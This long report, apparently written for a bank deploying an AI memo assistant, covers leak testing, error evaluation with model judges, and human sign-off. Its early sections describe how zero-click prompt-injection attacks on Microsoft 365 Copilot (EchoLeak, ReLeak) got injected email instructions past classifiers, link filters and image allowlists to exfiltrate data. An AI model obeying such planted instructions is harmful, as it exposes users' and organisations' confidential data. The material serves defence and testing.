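*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) lists what could have leaked: the whole chat history, anything Copilot had fetched from the organisation's emails and files, and details such as the names of the user and her employer. This could happen even if Copilot's delegated permissions worked as intended. *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* (heise online) notes that the data an employee is allowed to read can itself be sensitive.

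Microsoft had several defences, and Reddy and Gujral describe how each fell short. A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions but did not flag the email. A filter removed outside links from answers but missed some kinds of link. The browser would load images only from a list of approved addresses, but the list included a Microsoft service that would pass a request on to other servers.

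According to their timeline, Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, about four months after the report, and published an advisory on 11 June. The fix took about five months according to heise online. Customers did not have to install anything. Ravia knows of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack. Microsoft said that no customers were affected.

In the most recent comparable case, made public on 3 December 2026, Cato AI Labs (formerly Aim Security, now part of Cato Networks) reported three more zero-click weaknesses in Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes the three ways data could get out. One used images that Microsoft's Bing service fetched. Another relied on Microsoft's background processing to follow links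 in documents that Copilot had saved. The third used Copilot's tool for running code, whose isolated environment was meant to have no network access. Each could expose confidential information available to Copilot.

Cato reported the weaknesses between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed the one involving the code tool on 17 September, the one involving saved documents on 11 November and the one involving images on 15 November, again on its own servers. They stayed open for four to sixteen weeks after Cato reported them. Cato knows of no real attacks that used them.

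Two of the three weaknesses required Copilot to create a file or run code, which a strictly read-only assistant could not do. Only the image weakness would apply to an assistant that retrieves text and displays an answer. An organisation can therefore reduce its exposure by choosing a product with fewer abilities, or by turning off features where the vendor allows it.

The Next Web describes two similar attacks that other researchers found against versions of Copilot. Both required the user to click once. Microsoft learned of the first, Reprompt, in August 2025 and fixed the flaw in January 2026. The second, SearchLeak, worked against Copilot's enterprise search despite that service's extra safeguards.

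All of these cases are demonstrations by researchers, who had a professional interest in finding them, and none has a known victim, so they give little idea of how often criminals steal data this way. They are much better evidence of how well the defences work, because the same kind of attack kept succeeding against a large vendor that knew about the problem and had built several layers of protection.

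### What the defences cost

A bank can start protecting client data from attackers by removing one of Willison's three conditions. It can hardly remove untrusted content from the memo assistant, whose job is to read what clients send. Restricting such content is easier for other assistants. Meta suggests that an email assistant could process only messages from trusted senders, and Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft reportedly introduced options to keep outside communications away from Copilot in some contexts. These restrictions may cause the assistant to miss relevant information. They also provide incomplete protection, because a trusted colleague can forward a document that somebody else wrote.

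An assistant's access to private data is easier to reduce than to remove. If the assistant can read only the open case, an instruction the client plants can expose little that the client doesn't already know. A document from a former spouse or business partner is more dangerous, since its author may want to learn what else is in the file. Limiting the assistant to the open case also makes some memos less complete.

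The remaining condition, a way to send data out, is probably the easiest for the bank to remove. The assistant could work without web search, external links or external images, and save its drafts only to a folder inside the bank. The manager would then have to look up company registers and news reports herself. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found such attacks between 2023 and 2025, and says that vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route through which data could leave.

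Meta also describes a compromise in which an agent browses the internet first and loses its ability to communicate before it opens private data. The memo assistant could collect public information about an industry this way, but it could not safely search for the client by name, because even the fact that she is applying to a private bank may be confidential.

Data can leak through links and images in the assistant's output, so the software has to control both. The simplest method is to display every answer as plain text, but that removes charts and, more seriously, the clickable citations a manager needs to check a figure against its source. A better design is for the model to give only a document number, which the software turns into an internal link. Meta similarly recommends that a travel assistant visit only web addresses returned by trusted sources, not ones it constructs itself.

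A bank that needs some outside connections can limit them to a list of approved destinations. Staff must then maintain the list, and useful sites stay blocked until someone adds them. EchoLeak also showed that an approved address is safe only if the service behind it cannot forward a request elsewhere. Large vendors' lists are particularly hard to check for this because they may cover many related services.

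Filtering restricts users the least but gives the weakest guarantee. A filter can check incoming documents for instructions or outgoing answers for sensitive data. Willison is suspicious of products advertised as catching 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of succeeding, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 64% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failed attempts may do better.

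An output filter that blocks income figures and account numbers would block the memo itself, because the memo is about them. A more useful filter would block any client number in the draft that doesn't belong to the open case. This check is deterministic and adds almost no work for the manager, but it misses details about another client that appear without a client number.

### Whether prompt injection can be prevented

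The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that developers will ever fully solve prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model predicts the next piece of text from everything before it, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data.

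David C concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the confused deputy problem. An ordinary program can be fixed so that it checks whose authority it is using, but he thinks a model will always carry some risk of confusion. Developers can make attacks harder by training models to prioritise their instructions or by marking outside text as data, but he warns against products that claim to stop injection altogether. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may be a poor use for a language model.

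He therefore puts more weight on limiting what a confused model can do, through safeguards that don't depend on a model. He describes one proposal that a model should drop to the privileges of whoever wrote the text it is processing. For memos, a strict version would have the model read the client's documents in one step, without access to the bank's other data. A later step could compare the extracted figures with the salary benchmarks. The first step should pass on only fixed fields such as amounts and dates, because free text could carry the hidden instruction. The memo would lose detail, since much of a source-of-wealth story is not an amount or a date.

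Meta's rule implies slightly more optimism, since it applies only until research makes detection reliable. ReLeak, disclosed a year after David C wrote, fits his view better because Microsoft's protections against injection blocked none of the three attacks. Faisal quotes Cato's verdict that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells security products, and failures at one vendor don't prove that no defence will ever work. For someone deploying an assistant now, however, both positions lead to the same design, in which a successful injection exposes little sensitive data and provides no way to send it out.

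### Testing for leaks

A leak test checks whether these limits work in the actual system. The tester plants a made-up record with details that appear nowhere else, then asks questions and checks whether those details appear where they should not. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* describes a small test of this kind on the rule that failed in January. The tester sent an email labelled confidential about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot Chat about the project. With the rule working, Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content.

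The answer complied with a rule about content but still confirmed that the project existed. In this test the user had written the email, so they already knew that. At a bank, confirming that a record exists could be a serious leak. If a relationship manager asked about a report of suspicious transactions and the assistant replied that it could not show her the report, she would learn that there was one.

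For the memo assistant, testers could invent a client who made $7.3 million from a kelp-processing company called Brackwater. They would then ask how she made her money from several accounts with different rights:

| Account asking the question | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Her relationship manager, with her case open | The answer mentions Brackwater and the $7.3 million |
| The same manager, with another client's case open | No details, and no sign that the assistant found a file |
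| A manager who does not look after her | No details, and no sign that the client exists |

The test needs to include an account that should receive the answer. If that account gets nothing either, the search may be broken, and the other accounts' empty results are no evidence that the permissions work.

Testers should look for the marker in saved files and recorded outgoing network traffic as well as in the visible answer, because EchoLeak sent data out in a request that the user would not have noticed. The assistant may also paraphrase, and a search for "Brackwater" would miss an answer about a fortune made from seaweed that a person reading the transcript would recognise. To test resistance to injection, the bank can put harmless instructions in some of the planted documents and check whether they affect the output or cause outside requests.

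The results apply only to the configuration tested. A new model, a changed prompt, a different permission or an added feature can open a route that was closed before, so the bank should repeat the tests after each change. It should also run them on a schedule, because a vendor can change a hosted service without the customer knowing. An organisation that had stopped testing its confidentiality rule could have missed the January fault. A daily test with labelled emails in every folder would probably have found the fault, which a test of the inbox alone would have missed.

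### What 300 clean tests establish

If the bank sends 300 probes and finds no leaks, the true leak rate could still be above zero, because a rare leak may not appear in a sample of that size. The rule of three gives an upper bound on that rate.

If each probe has the same probability p of causing a leak, and the probes are independent, the chance of seeing no leaks in n probes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

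(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is approximately 3/n. With 300 probes the bound is 3/300, or 1%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of a clean result would be less than 5%.

Assume that each of the hypothetical bank's 1,000 monthly memos takes ten queries, another invented figure, for a total of 10,000 queries a month. A rate of 1% would mean 100 leaks a month. The clean test does not suggest that there are 100, and there may be none. It just cannot rule out a number that large. Reducing the bound takes many more probes:

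| Probes with no leaks | 95% upper bound on the leak rate | Leaks still possible in 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | About 1% | Up to 100 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | Up to 10 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | Up to 1 |

A single leak in 300 probes would raise the bound to about 1.6%. The bank should investigate that leak before calculating anything, because one wrong permission may affect thousands of files.

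The bound is reliable only to the extent that the probes resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of a question about one client mostly test that client's permissions. It is better to spread the probes across roles, folders and document types, and to include awkward cases, such as a manager who has just handed over a client.

The rule does not work for attackers, because they do not choose their inputs at random. Before Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, a company could have asked Copilot 30,000 ordinary questions without a leak and still been exposed to an attack through a single email. For attacks, it is more useful to test each possible way out by attempting an outside request from the chat window, the saved files and any tool that runs code. These tests are necessary even where the documentation says a route is closed. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft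 365 Copilot* (2026) notes that Copilot's code environment had a documented block on outbound traffic, but the researchers got data out through it anyway.

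## Testing drafts and recommendations for errors

A memo can pass every leak test and still misstate where a client's money came from. Errors are also harder to test for than leaks. A tester can check for leaks by planting a made-up detail and searching for it, but finding errors requires knowing what a correct draft would contain.

### Kinds of error

Suppose a client's documents show that she and two partners sold a printing company in 2014 for $5 million, of which she received $2 million. She had bought her stake with a loan from her brother. A draft memo about her could go wrong in five ways:

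| Kind of error | Example in the draft |
|---|---|
| Invented fact | She inherited $1 million from an aunt. No document mentions an inheritance. |
| Claim its source does not support | She received $5 million from the sale. The draft cites the sale contract, which gives her $2 million. |
| Wrong attribution | She received $2 million, which is correct, but the draft cites a tax return that does not mention the sale. |
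| Omission | The draft leaves out the brother's loan, so nobody asks where his money came from. |
| Sound facts, bad recommendation | Every figure is right, but the draft concludes that the sale explains a fortune of $9 million. |

A tester can find the invented inheritance by searching the case file, but has to read the contract to discover that the $5 million is unsupported. Judging the recommendation requires someone who knows how people acquire $9 million.

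Most of the careful studies of such errors come from medicine, largely because of AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, collected examples from doctors at the University of California, Davis. One draft recorded the patient as taking an anxiety medication that the patient's spouse took. Another left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes an assistant that wrongly treated an accurate blood-oxygen reading of 95% as abnormal, without allowing for Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

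The evaluators in that study counted the oxygen error as a hallucination, but others might call it bad advice, so error counts from different studies may not include the same kinds of error. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), a vendor preprint, argues that evaluators should not count legitimate medical inference as fabrication. Vendors benefit from a narrower definition of fabrication, but the point is reasonable. If a memo adds up ten years of payslips, the total may be correct even though it appears in no document. A bank can decide in advance to count a calculation or inference as supported if the draft shows what it is based on.

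### Why omissions are hard to see in a finished draft

A missing loan is harder to catch than an invented figure, which a suspicious reader can see in the draft and check. To notice the omission, the relationship manager would have to remember the loan from documents she may know mainly through the draft.

*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about summaries of hospital records. A reviewer can find hallucinations by checking each claim in the summary, but to find omissions they must go through the whole record, decide which facts matter and then see whether the summary covers them. The paper cites a review in which clinicians found 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations in 147 AI-generated summaries.

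People and models can also disagree about which facts matter. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had two leading models grade the importance of the same clinical details. The models' agreement was only 0.18 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With a written rubric, a different pair of models reached 0.66 on a larger set of details. An evaluation that counts omissions therefore needs a written rule for which facts belong in the document.

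A fact can also be missing from the place where the next reader will look for it but still appear elsewhere in the document. About a third of the facts that Fox and colleagues traced in clinical notes appeared in more than one place. When they removed a fact's main statement but left a full restatement under another heading, neither of their two best detection methods worked.

### An evaluation from start to finish

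The hypothetical bank would start with real cases, because made-up ones tend to be tidier than what clients upload. A random sample of past cases lets it estimate how often drafts go wrong. It can add difficult cases, such as poor scans or accounts in several currencies, to find weaknesses. It should report those results separately, or they will inflate the estimated error rate.

Before anyone sees a draft, a person who knows the work reads the client's documents and lists the facts the memo must contain. For the printing-company client, these include her share of the sale, the date and the brother's loan. Writing the list first keeps a fluent draft from influencing the list.

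The testers then split each draft into claims small enough to be true or false. "She sold her share of a printing company in 2014 for $2 million and invested the money in property" contains at least four: that she sold the share, when, for how much and what she did with the money. If the testers marked the whole sentence right or wrong, their results would not show whether it contained one mistake or four.

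Next they look up each claim in the source the draft cites, and they check that the draft includes each required fact. The first check alone can find invented claims, but it will never find an omission such as the missing loan.

The software may report the share of a draft's claims that have support, but a draft with a high share can still contain a serious error. *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* uses two thresholds for this share. Under the strict one, a single unsupported claim counts against a note. The relaxed one allows up to 5% of claims to be unsupported, so a note with 20 claims could pass with one false claim, even if that claim was the dose of a drug.

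The testers also grade each error by the harm it could do. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) classes an error as major if it could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The equivalent for a memo is a material error. Taylor and colleagues graded errors from 0 to 5 and combined the grades into a quality score out of 4, but a note with one error of the worst grade and no other fault still scores 3. The bank would do better to count the drafts that contain at least one material error.

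Finally, the bank writes down its pass mark before it looks at any results. Otherwise the staff who built the assistant will be tempted to accept whatever score it gets. The pass mark should specify the largest acceptable share of drafts with a material error, and whether that limit applies to the best estimate of the share or to the upper end of its uncertainty range.

Ontario's auditor found that the province gave accuracy, security and bias limited weight when choosing AI scribe vendors and relied heavily on the vendors' own claims, according to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026). Later tests found problems in all 20 products. About 45% fabricated content, and more than half included incorrect medical information. JMIR reports that doctors objected that the audit ignored their duty to review each note, and that one pointed out that the tests dated from 2024. Both objections matter when estimating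 how much harm the products were likely to cause, but neither justifies buying them without testing them.

### Experts, reference answers and model judges

Expert graders can judge how important an error is and catch a bad recommendation, but their time is expensive. Asgari and colleagues recruited 50 doctors to check 12,999 sentences. Two doctors reviewed each sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. Taylor and colleagues asked doctors to grade drafts from their own clinics. Entering a grade took a median of 38 seconds, but the doctors were volunteers working partly from memory, and they graded fewer than 5% of the notes.

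A reference answer is a document that testers treat as correct and compare with each draft. The comparison is easy, but the reference may be wrong. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written reference notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 and 7.1 per note in the two collections. A draft that correctly included something the clinician forgot could lose marks. For the same reason, the bank's required facts should come from client documents, not old memos.

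The cheapest way to grade thousands of drafts is to have a second language model judge them. Fox and colleagues tested eight designs for such a judge on pairs of notes that were identical except for one planted error. The judges gave the flawed note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when the error was something added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission, where guessing would score 50%. Doctors may not share this weakness, since those in a planted-error study that Fox and colleagues cite caught omissions about as often as objective errors.

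Rewording the judge's instructions and taking votes among several judgements did not help enough to be useful. Having the judge first list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one is in the note helped more, though both versions of this method still missed most omissions. One version, which used a series of separate model calls, caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of sound ones. The other did the same work in a single call and caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms.

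Lin and colleagues trained a small model on 5,000 hospital stays to predict which sentences in a patient's record a clinician would include in a summary. A language model then checked whether a new summary covered the 100 highest-ranked sentences. Two clinicians reviewed the system's top ten suspected omissions for each of 25 summaries drafted by Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 for a method that used a language model both to judge importance and to check coverage. Checking a summary cost between 3 and 13 cents.

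A bank could train a similar tool on its archive of memos. But the tool would learn what past authors chose to include, so if they usually left out family loans, it would probably treat those loans as unimportant.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

A model judge misses some flawed drafts and flags some sound ones, so if it flags 8% of drafts, the true share of flawed drafts is probably not 8%. The bank can correct for this if it knows the judge's sensitivity (the share of flawed drafts it flags) and specificity (the share of sound drafts it passes). To estimate both, the bank has experts grade a calibration set of drafts that the judge has also graded.

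Assume, with invented figures, that sensitivity is 0.80, specificity is 0.96 and the judge flags 40 of 500 drafts. If t is the true share of flawed drafts, then

flagged rate = sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t)

The first term is the flawed drafts the judge catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for t gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

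= (0.08 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.76, or about 5.3%

In 1,000 drafts, about 53 would be flawed. The judge would flag 42 of those, miss 11 and raise 38 false alarms, so almost half of its 80 flags would be wrong. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model judges. (They estimate the share of correct answers instead of flawed ones, so their sensitivity is the specificity here, and the reverse.)

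The 5.3% is an estimate, because another 500 drafts would give a different flagged rate. The standard error of the flagged rate is √(0.08 × 0.92 / 500), or about 1.2 percentage points. Dividing by 0.76, as the correction does, raises it to 1.6 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 2.1% to 8.4%. At 1,000 memos a month, that is 21 to 84 flawed drafts. A bank that accepts up to 6% flawed drafts would pass the assistant if it used the best estimate but fail it if it used the upper limit.

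This interval assumes that the bank knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity exactly. If it measured them on 100 flawed and 200 sound drafts, the variance formula from Lee and colleagues widens the interval to about 0.6% to 9.9%. Most of the added width comes from uncertainty about specificity, because most drafts are sound and a small error in the false-alarm rate therefore shifts the result substantially. With 1,000 sound drafts in the calibration set, the interval shrinks to about 1.7% to 8.8%. Experts may find it tedious to read hundreds of sound memos, but this use of their time improves the estimate most.

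The correction also needs a reasonably good judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge's sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. The better of the two omission detectors from Fox and colleagues comes close to this, with 36.9% sensitivity and a 6.2% false-alarm rate. If it flagged 8% of 500 drafts, the corrected omission rate would be 5.9%, give or take 7.7 points, so the bank could not tell whether its assistant had a serious omission problem or none.

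The judge may also be less reliable on real drafts than on the calibration set. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of reviewers' comments on scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The correction then assumed these values held for all 65,704 pairs. A bank that plants errors in drafts to calibrate its judge makes a similar assumption, but planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. If the judge in the example caught only half of the natural errors, the same 8% flagged rate would mean 8.7% of drafts were flawed.

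### Measured error rates

Published error rates vary widely. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for hallucinations. Some of this spread comes from differences in what researchers counted. Larger studies that show this include the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded answers about the news, and *RxScribe Bench* (2026), a test of how well models read Indian outpatient prescriptions.

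| Study | What produced the text | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | GPT-4, 450 clinical notes | Note sentences with invented content | 1.47% |
| | | Transcript sentences wrongly left out | 3.45% |
| Taylor and colleagues | One AI scribe in 2024, 356 notes | Notes with an omission | 18% |
| | | Notes with a hallucination | 11.5% |
| | | Notes with a potentially serious error | 5.3% |
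| Fox and colleagues | Three AI scribes in commercial use, 565 notes | Notes with at least one verified failure | 31.3% |
| EBU | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, over 3,000 answers | Answers with a significant issue | 45% |
| *RxScribe Bench* | GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 | Fabricated items per run | 2.95, 3.06 and 3.69 |

The 1.47% figure is less reassuring when errors are counted per note. The 450 notes contained 84 major hallucinations, about one for every five notes, and 286 major omissions, almost two for every three. Hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major, but omissions were so much more common that they accounted for most of the major errors. Taylor and colleagues found a more even balance, with potentially serious hallucinations in nine notes and potentially serious omissions in seven.

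Asgari and colleagues tested their own product on the same 25 consultations under 18 different set-ups, some of which they rejected. The 1.47% is therefore an average over good and bad designs, not the rate of any single product. One of their best set-ups produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions in 25 notes. Fox and colleagues' 31.3% comes from products in use and is probably a better guide to what a buyer gets. It falls to 24.8% if we exclude invented identity details and dates, since a patient record would normally supply the real ones.

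Other tests compare AI with people. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports on a Veterans Health Administration study in which 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits. Blinded raters scored the human notes higher every time. The recordings included accented speech, background noise and a visit in which both speakers wore masks, according to NEJM Clinician. The vendors are undisclosed, and five visits are too few to estimate how often a scribe fails in ordinary use.

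The news study has a large sample and a broad definition of failure. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* breaks down the 45% figure, reporting serious sourcing problems in 31% of answers and major accuracy issues in 20%. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, which EBU (2025) attributes largely to poor sourcing. An assistant that summarises uploaded documents has an easier job than one that has to find and choose current news, so the bank should not expect the same failure rate. The sourcing figure is still relevant because a relationship manager relies on a memo's citations to check its contents.

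Legal research tools have a similar problem with citations. In 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford put more than 200 questions to commercial products that retrieve legal documents before answering. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that did not support it, and found rates of 17% to 33%. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI reported that ChatGPT and three specialist products all scored above a group of lawyers on legal research questions. The two tests used different questions and grading, so comparing them does not show how much the hallucination rate fell.

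Newer models seem to make fewer errors on a given task. In *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, a newer and larger model did significantly better than an earlier one with the same prompt, partly because it wrote longer notes that left less out. EBU/BBC also found some improvement over an earlier BBC study, although the results are not directly comparable. But the prescription test, from September 2026, shows that recent models still invent things when the source is incomplete. Most of their fabrications about medicines were wrong guesses at a drug's generic name, which the prescriptions did not give.

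These studies are more useful for choosing which errors to test for in memos than for predicting the error rate. Most cover models at least one generation old, and none covers source-of-wealth documents.

### Deloitte's refunded report

In July 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report to the Australian government on the Targeted Compliance Framework, which enforces welfare recipients' obligations. A welfare academic noticed errors in its references, and a journalist sent the government a list of them on 22 August. Correspondence released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) includes the list. The report cited two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that they do not exist, and a journal article that could not be traced. It also gave a real article the wrong title and cited it for a point that, according to the journalist,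 the article does not make. Paoli (2025) reports that the Deloitte report also included a fabricated quote from a federal court judgment.

Deloitte explained the cause in a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) released. At the end of the project, the team had used ChatGPT and an in-house tool running GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o for two publishing tasks: shortening a summary of a court case, and completing and formatting the citations. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. In October Deloitte (2025) apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

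The simplest check would have been to compare the references before and after formatting, which takes a few lines of ordinary code. Deloitte had given the tool a complete list of sources, so any work in the output that was not on that list needed an explanation. If an invented reference was already on the list, searching for it in a library catalogue or the journal's index would have exposed it. Searching the judgment for the quoted words would have caught the fabricated quote.

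A catalogue search would also have shown that the report gave the wrong title for the real article, but somebody had to read the article to find that the report cited it for the wrong point. Lawyers' court filings can be checked for invented references in the same way.

The errors probably got through because formatting citations seems too minor to need an evaluation. The equivalent in a memo assistant would be a button that tidies a finished draft. If the bank tests only the first draft, it will miss any errors the button introduces.

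The government asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587, less than a quarter of the A$440,000 contract, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). Deloitte supplied a corrected report in September and maintained that the errors did not affect its findings. The government's page for the report, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), lists more corrections in February 2026.

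### When a pass expires

As with leak tests, a pass covers only the configuration tested, and for errors that includes the kinds of document.

Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 list the facts in a transcript before writing the note, which seemed like an improvement but made the notes much worse. Compared with an earlier set-up on the same 25 consultations, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47. Listing facts first did help the judges that Fox and colleagues tested, so a technique that improves the checking of a document can make the writing of one worse. Other changes helped, such as a revised prompt with new style rules that cut major omissions from 24 to 10, but the team could not have known which changes would help without rerunning the test.

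IMDA recommends a formal process for managing changes because even small changes can have outsized effects, especially in complex systems. Changes in the documents clients send are easy to overlook because nobody at the bank has to approve them. If the bank tested its assistant on typed English payslips and then wins clients who send photographs of handwritten Indonesian contracts, a growing share of the assistant's work will involve documents unlike those in the test.

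After a planned change, the bank can run the old and new versions on the same cases and compare the results case by case, which shows differences more clearly than using two separate samples. A fixed set of cases becomes a less reliable test as engineers adjust the prompt to handle those particular cases well. For this reason, Fox and colleagues kept 47 consultations out of all their prompt optimisation. The bank could reserve some cases for the final test and grade a fresh sample of live drafts each month.

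The judge also needs to be recalibrated when the drafting model changes. Reusing the old sensitivity and specificity assumes that the judge spots the new model's mistakes as well as it spotted the old model's. Fox and colleagues found that no threshold set on their benchmark carried over to notes from commercial scribes. A newer model may make fewer errors, but ones that are harder to recognise. With the old calibration, the corrected error rate would then fall further than the true rate.

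## Which steps need human sign-off and what makes it valid

An assistant that passes its tests will still get some drafts wrong. The hypothetical bank's 50 flawed drafts a month can do harm only when somebody relies on one, for instance by opening an account for a client whose money came from fraud. Someone has to approve the memo before anyone relies on it, so the bank must decide which steps need approval and what the approver has to do.

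### Consequential steps

A step is consequential if it is hard to reverse, creates liability or significantly affects a person.

IMDA recommends human approval at four kinds of checkpoint. The first is high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, making final decisions in fields like healthcare or law, or doing anything that may trigger liability. The second is irreversible actions, such as permanent deletion, payments and sending communications. The third is unusual behavior by the agent, such as opening a database unrelated to its work or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. The fourth is any limit the user sets, such as a maximum price for purchases.

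Reversibility and liability come directly from this list. The effect on a person comes from data protection law. It is not one of IMDA's headings, although final decisions about health or legal rights will usually affect someone. Leaving it out would create a gap. For example, a bank that turns an applicant away can reconsider a week later and usually owes her nothing, so the refusal looks minor on reversibility and liability alone, even though it leaves her without an account.

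When the assistant behaves unusually, a closer review is a better response than an extra approval step. If most memos draw on 40 documents and one draws on two, the bank can send that memo to a more experienced reviewer.

Some official advice is stricter. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, recommends using agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The memo assistant handles sensitive data all day. However, the agencies are concerned with systems meant to run without continuous human intervention, which they distinguish from generative AI, whose output people read and act on.

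### The memo assistant's steps

The table applies the three tests to the hypothetical bank.

| Step | Hard to reverse | Creates liability | Significantly affects the client | Who signs off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the case file and write a draft | No | No | No | Nobody |
| Email the client to ask for a missing document | Yes | Rarely | Rarely | Relationship manager |
| Submit the memo for compliance review | No | No | Not directly | Relationship manager |
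| Approve the memo as the bank's evidence | Partly | Yes | Yes | Compliance reviewer |
| Accept or reject the client | Partly | Yes | Yes | Compliance reviewer |
| Report a suspicion to the authorities | Yes | Yes | Yes | The officer responsible for such reports |

Submitting the memo for review is a borderline case. It meets none of the three tests, because the memo stays inside the bank, the reviewer can send it back, and the client notices nothing. Adding a signature could also weaken the review. If two people sign, each may expect the other to find the mistakes, and the bank may pay for two reviews that together catch fewer mistakes than one would.

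The bank should still require the relationship manager's signature, because she is the last person in the process who has met the client. If the client mentioned a brother's loan over lunch and the draft leaves it out, a compliance reviewer is unlikely to notice. The two signatures should cover different things so that responsibility isn't duplicated. The manager confirms that the facts are right and that she knows of nothing missing. The reviewer decides whether the evidence is good enough for the bank to accept the client.

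### What a valid sign-off needs

The approver has to be a named person with the authority, knowledge and time to refuse. She also has to see the sources, and her approval should apply only to the exact version she read.

Recording the approver's name, rather than only her department, lets others ask her why she was satisfied and makes it clear who is responsible for what. In one of IMDA's case studies, PwC Singapore has a system that drafts research sections for internal reports. The subject specialists who use it check each draft for accuracy and completeness before anyone relies on it, while the team that built the system monitors changes to the model. A specialist who approves a report is therefore responsible for that report, but not for model updates.

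Reviewers can have the authority to refuse on paper but not in practice. If approving a memo takes one click, but rejecting it requires a written explanation and a call from the manager whose bonus depends on the client, most reviewers will learn to approve. IMDA suggests that for high-risk actions the reviewer should give a written justification before either approving or rejecting, which makes the two equally laborious.

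Reviewers mostly need to know the subject. IMDA gives the example of a person who has an AI write software but lacks the engineering skill to judge whether the code is robust. Reviewers also need to know where the tool tends to fail. X0PA, a recruitment software company, trains its users to expect that its agents may misread unusual careers. An AI that drafts memos might similarly misread a family business with no published accounts.

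Review time is easy to neglect, even though it is simple to calculate. Suppose a proper review of a memo takes 45 minutes and a reviewer has 150 hours a month (both figures are invented). The bank's 1,000 monthly memos then take 750 hours, or five full-time reviewers. Two reviewers would have time for only 18 minutes per memo, whatever the policy requires. The assistant makes the shortage worse because it speeds up drafting, so memos can arrive faster than reviewers can check them.

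The reviewer must be able to see the client's documents as well as the draft. The model's explanation is no substitute, since IMDA warns that it may not reflect how the model reached its output. IMDA also wants approval requests to be short and clear, without long logs or raw data, which seems to conflict with showing the reviewer hundreds of pages. Linking each claim in the memo to the page that supports it solves most of the problem. But a fact the memo omits has no link, so the review screen should also list the uploaded documents that the draft never cites. Ordinary software can produce this list, which would include the brother's loan agreement.

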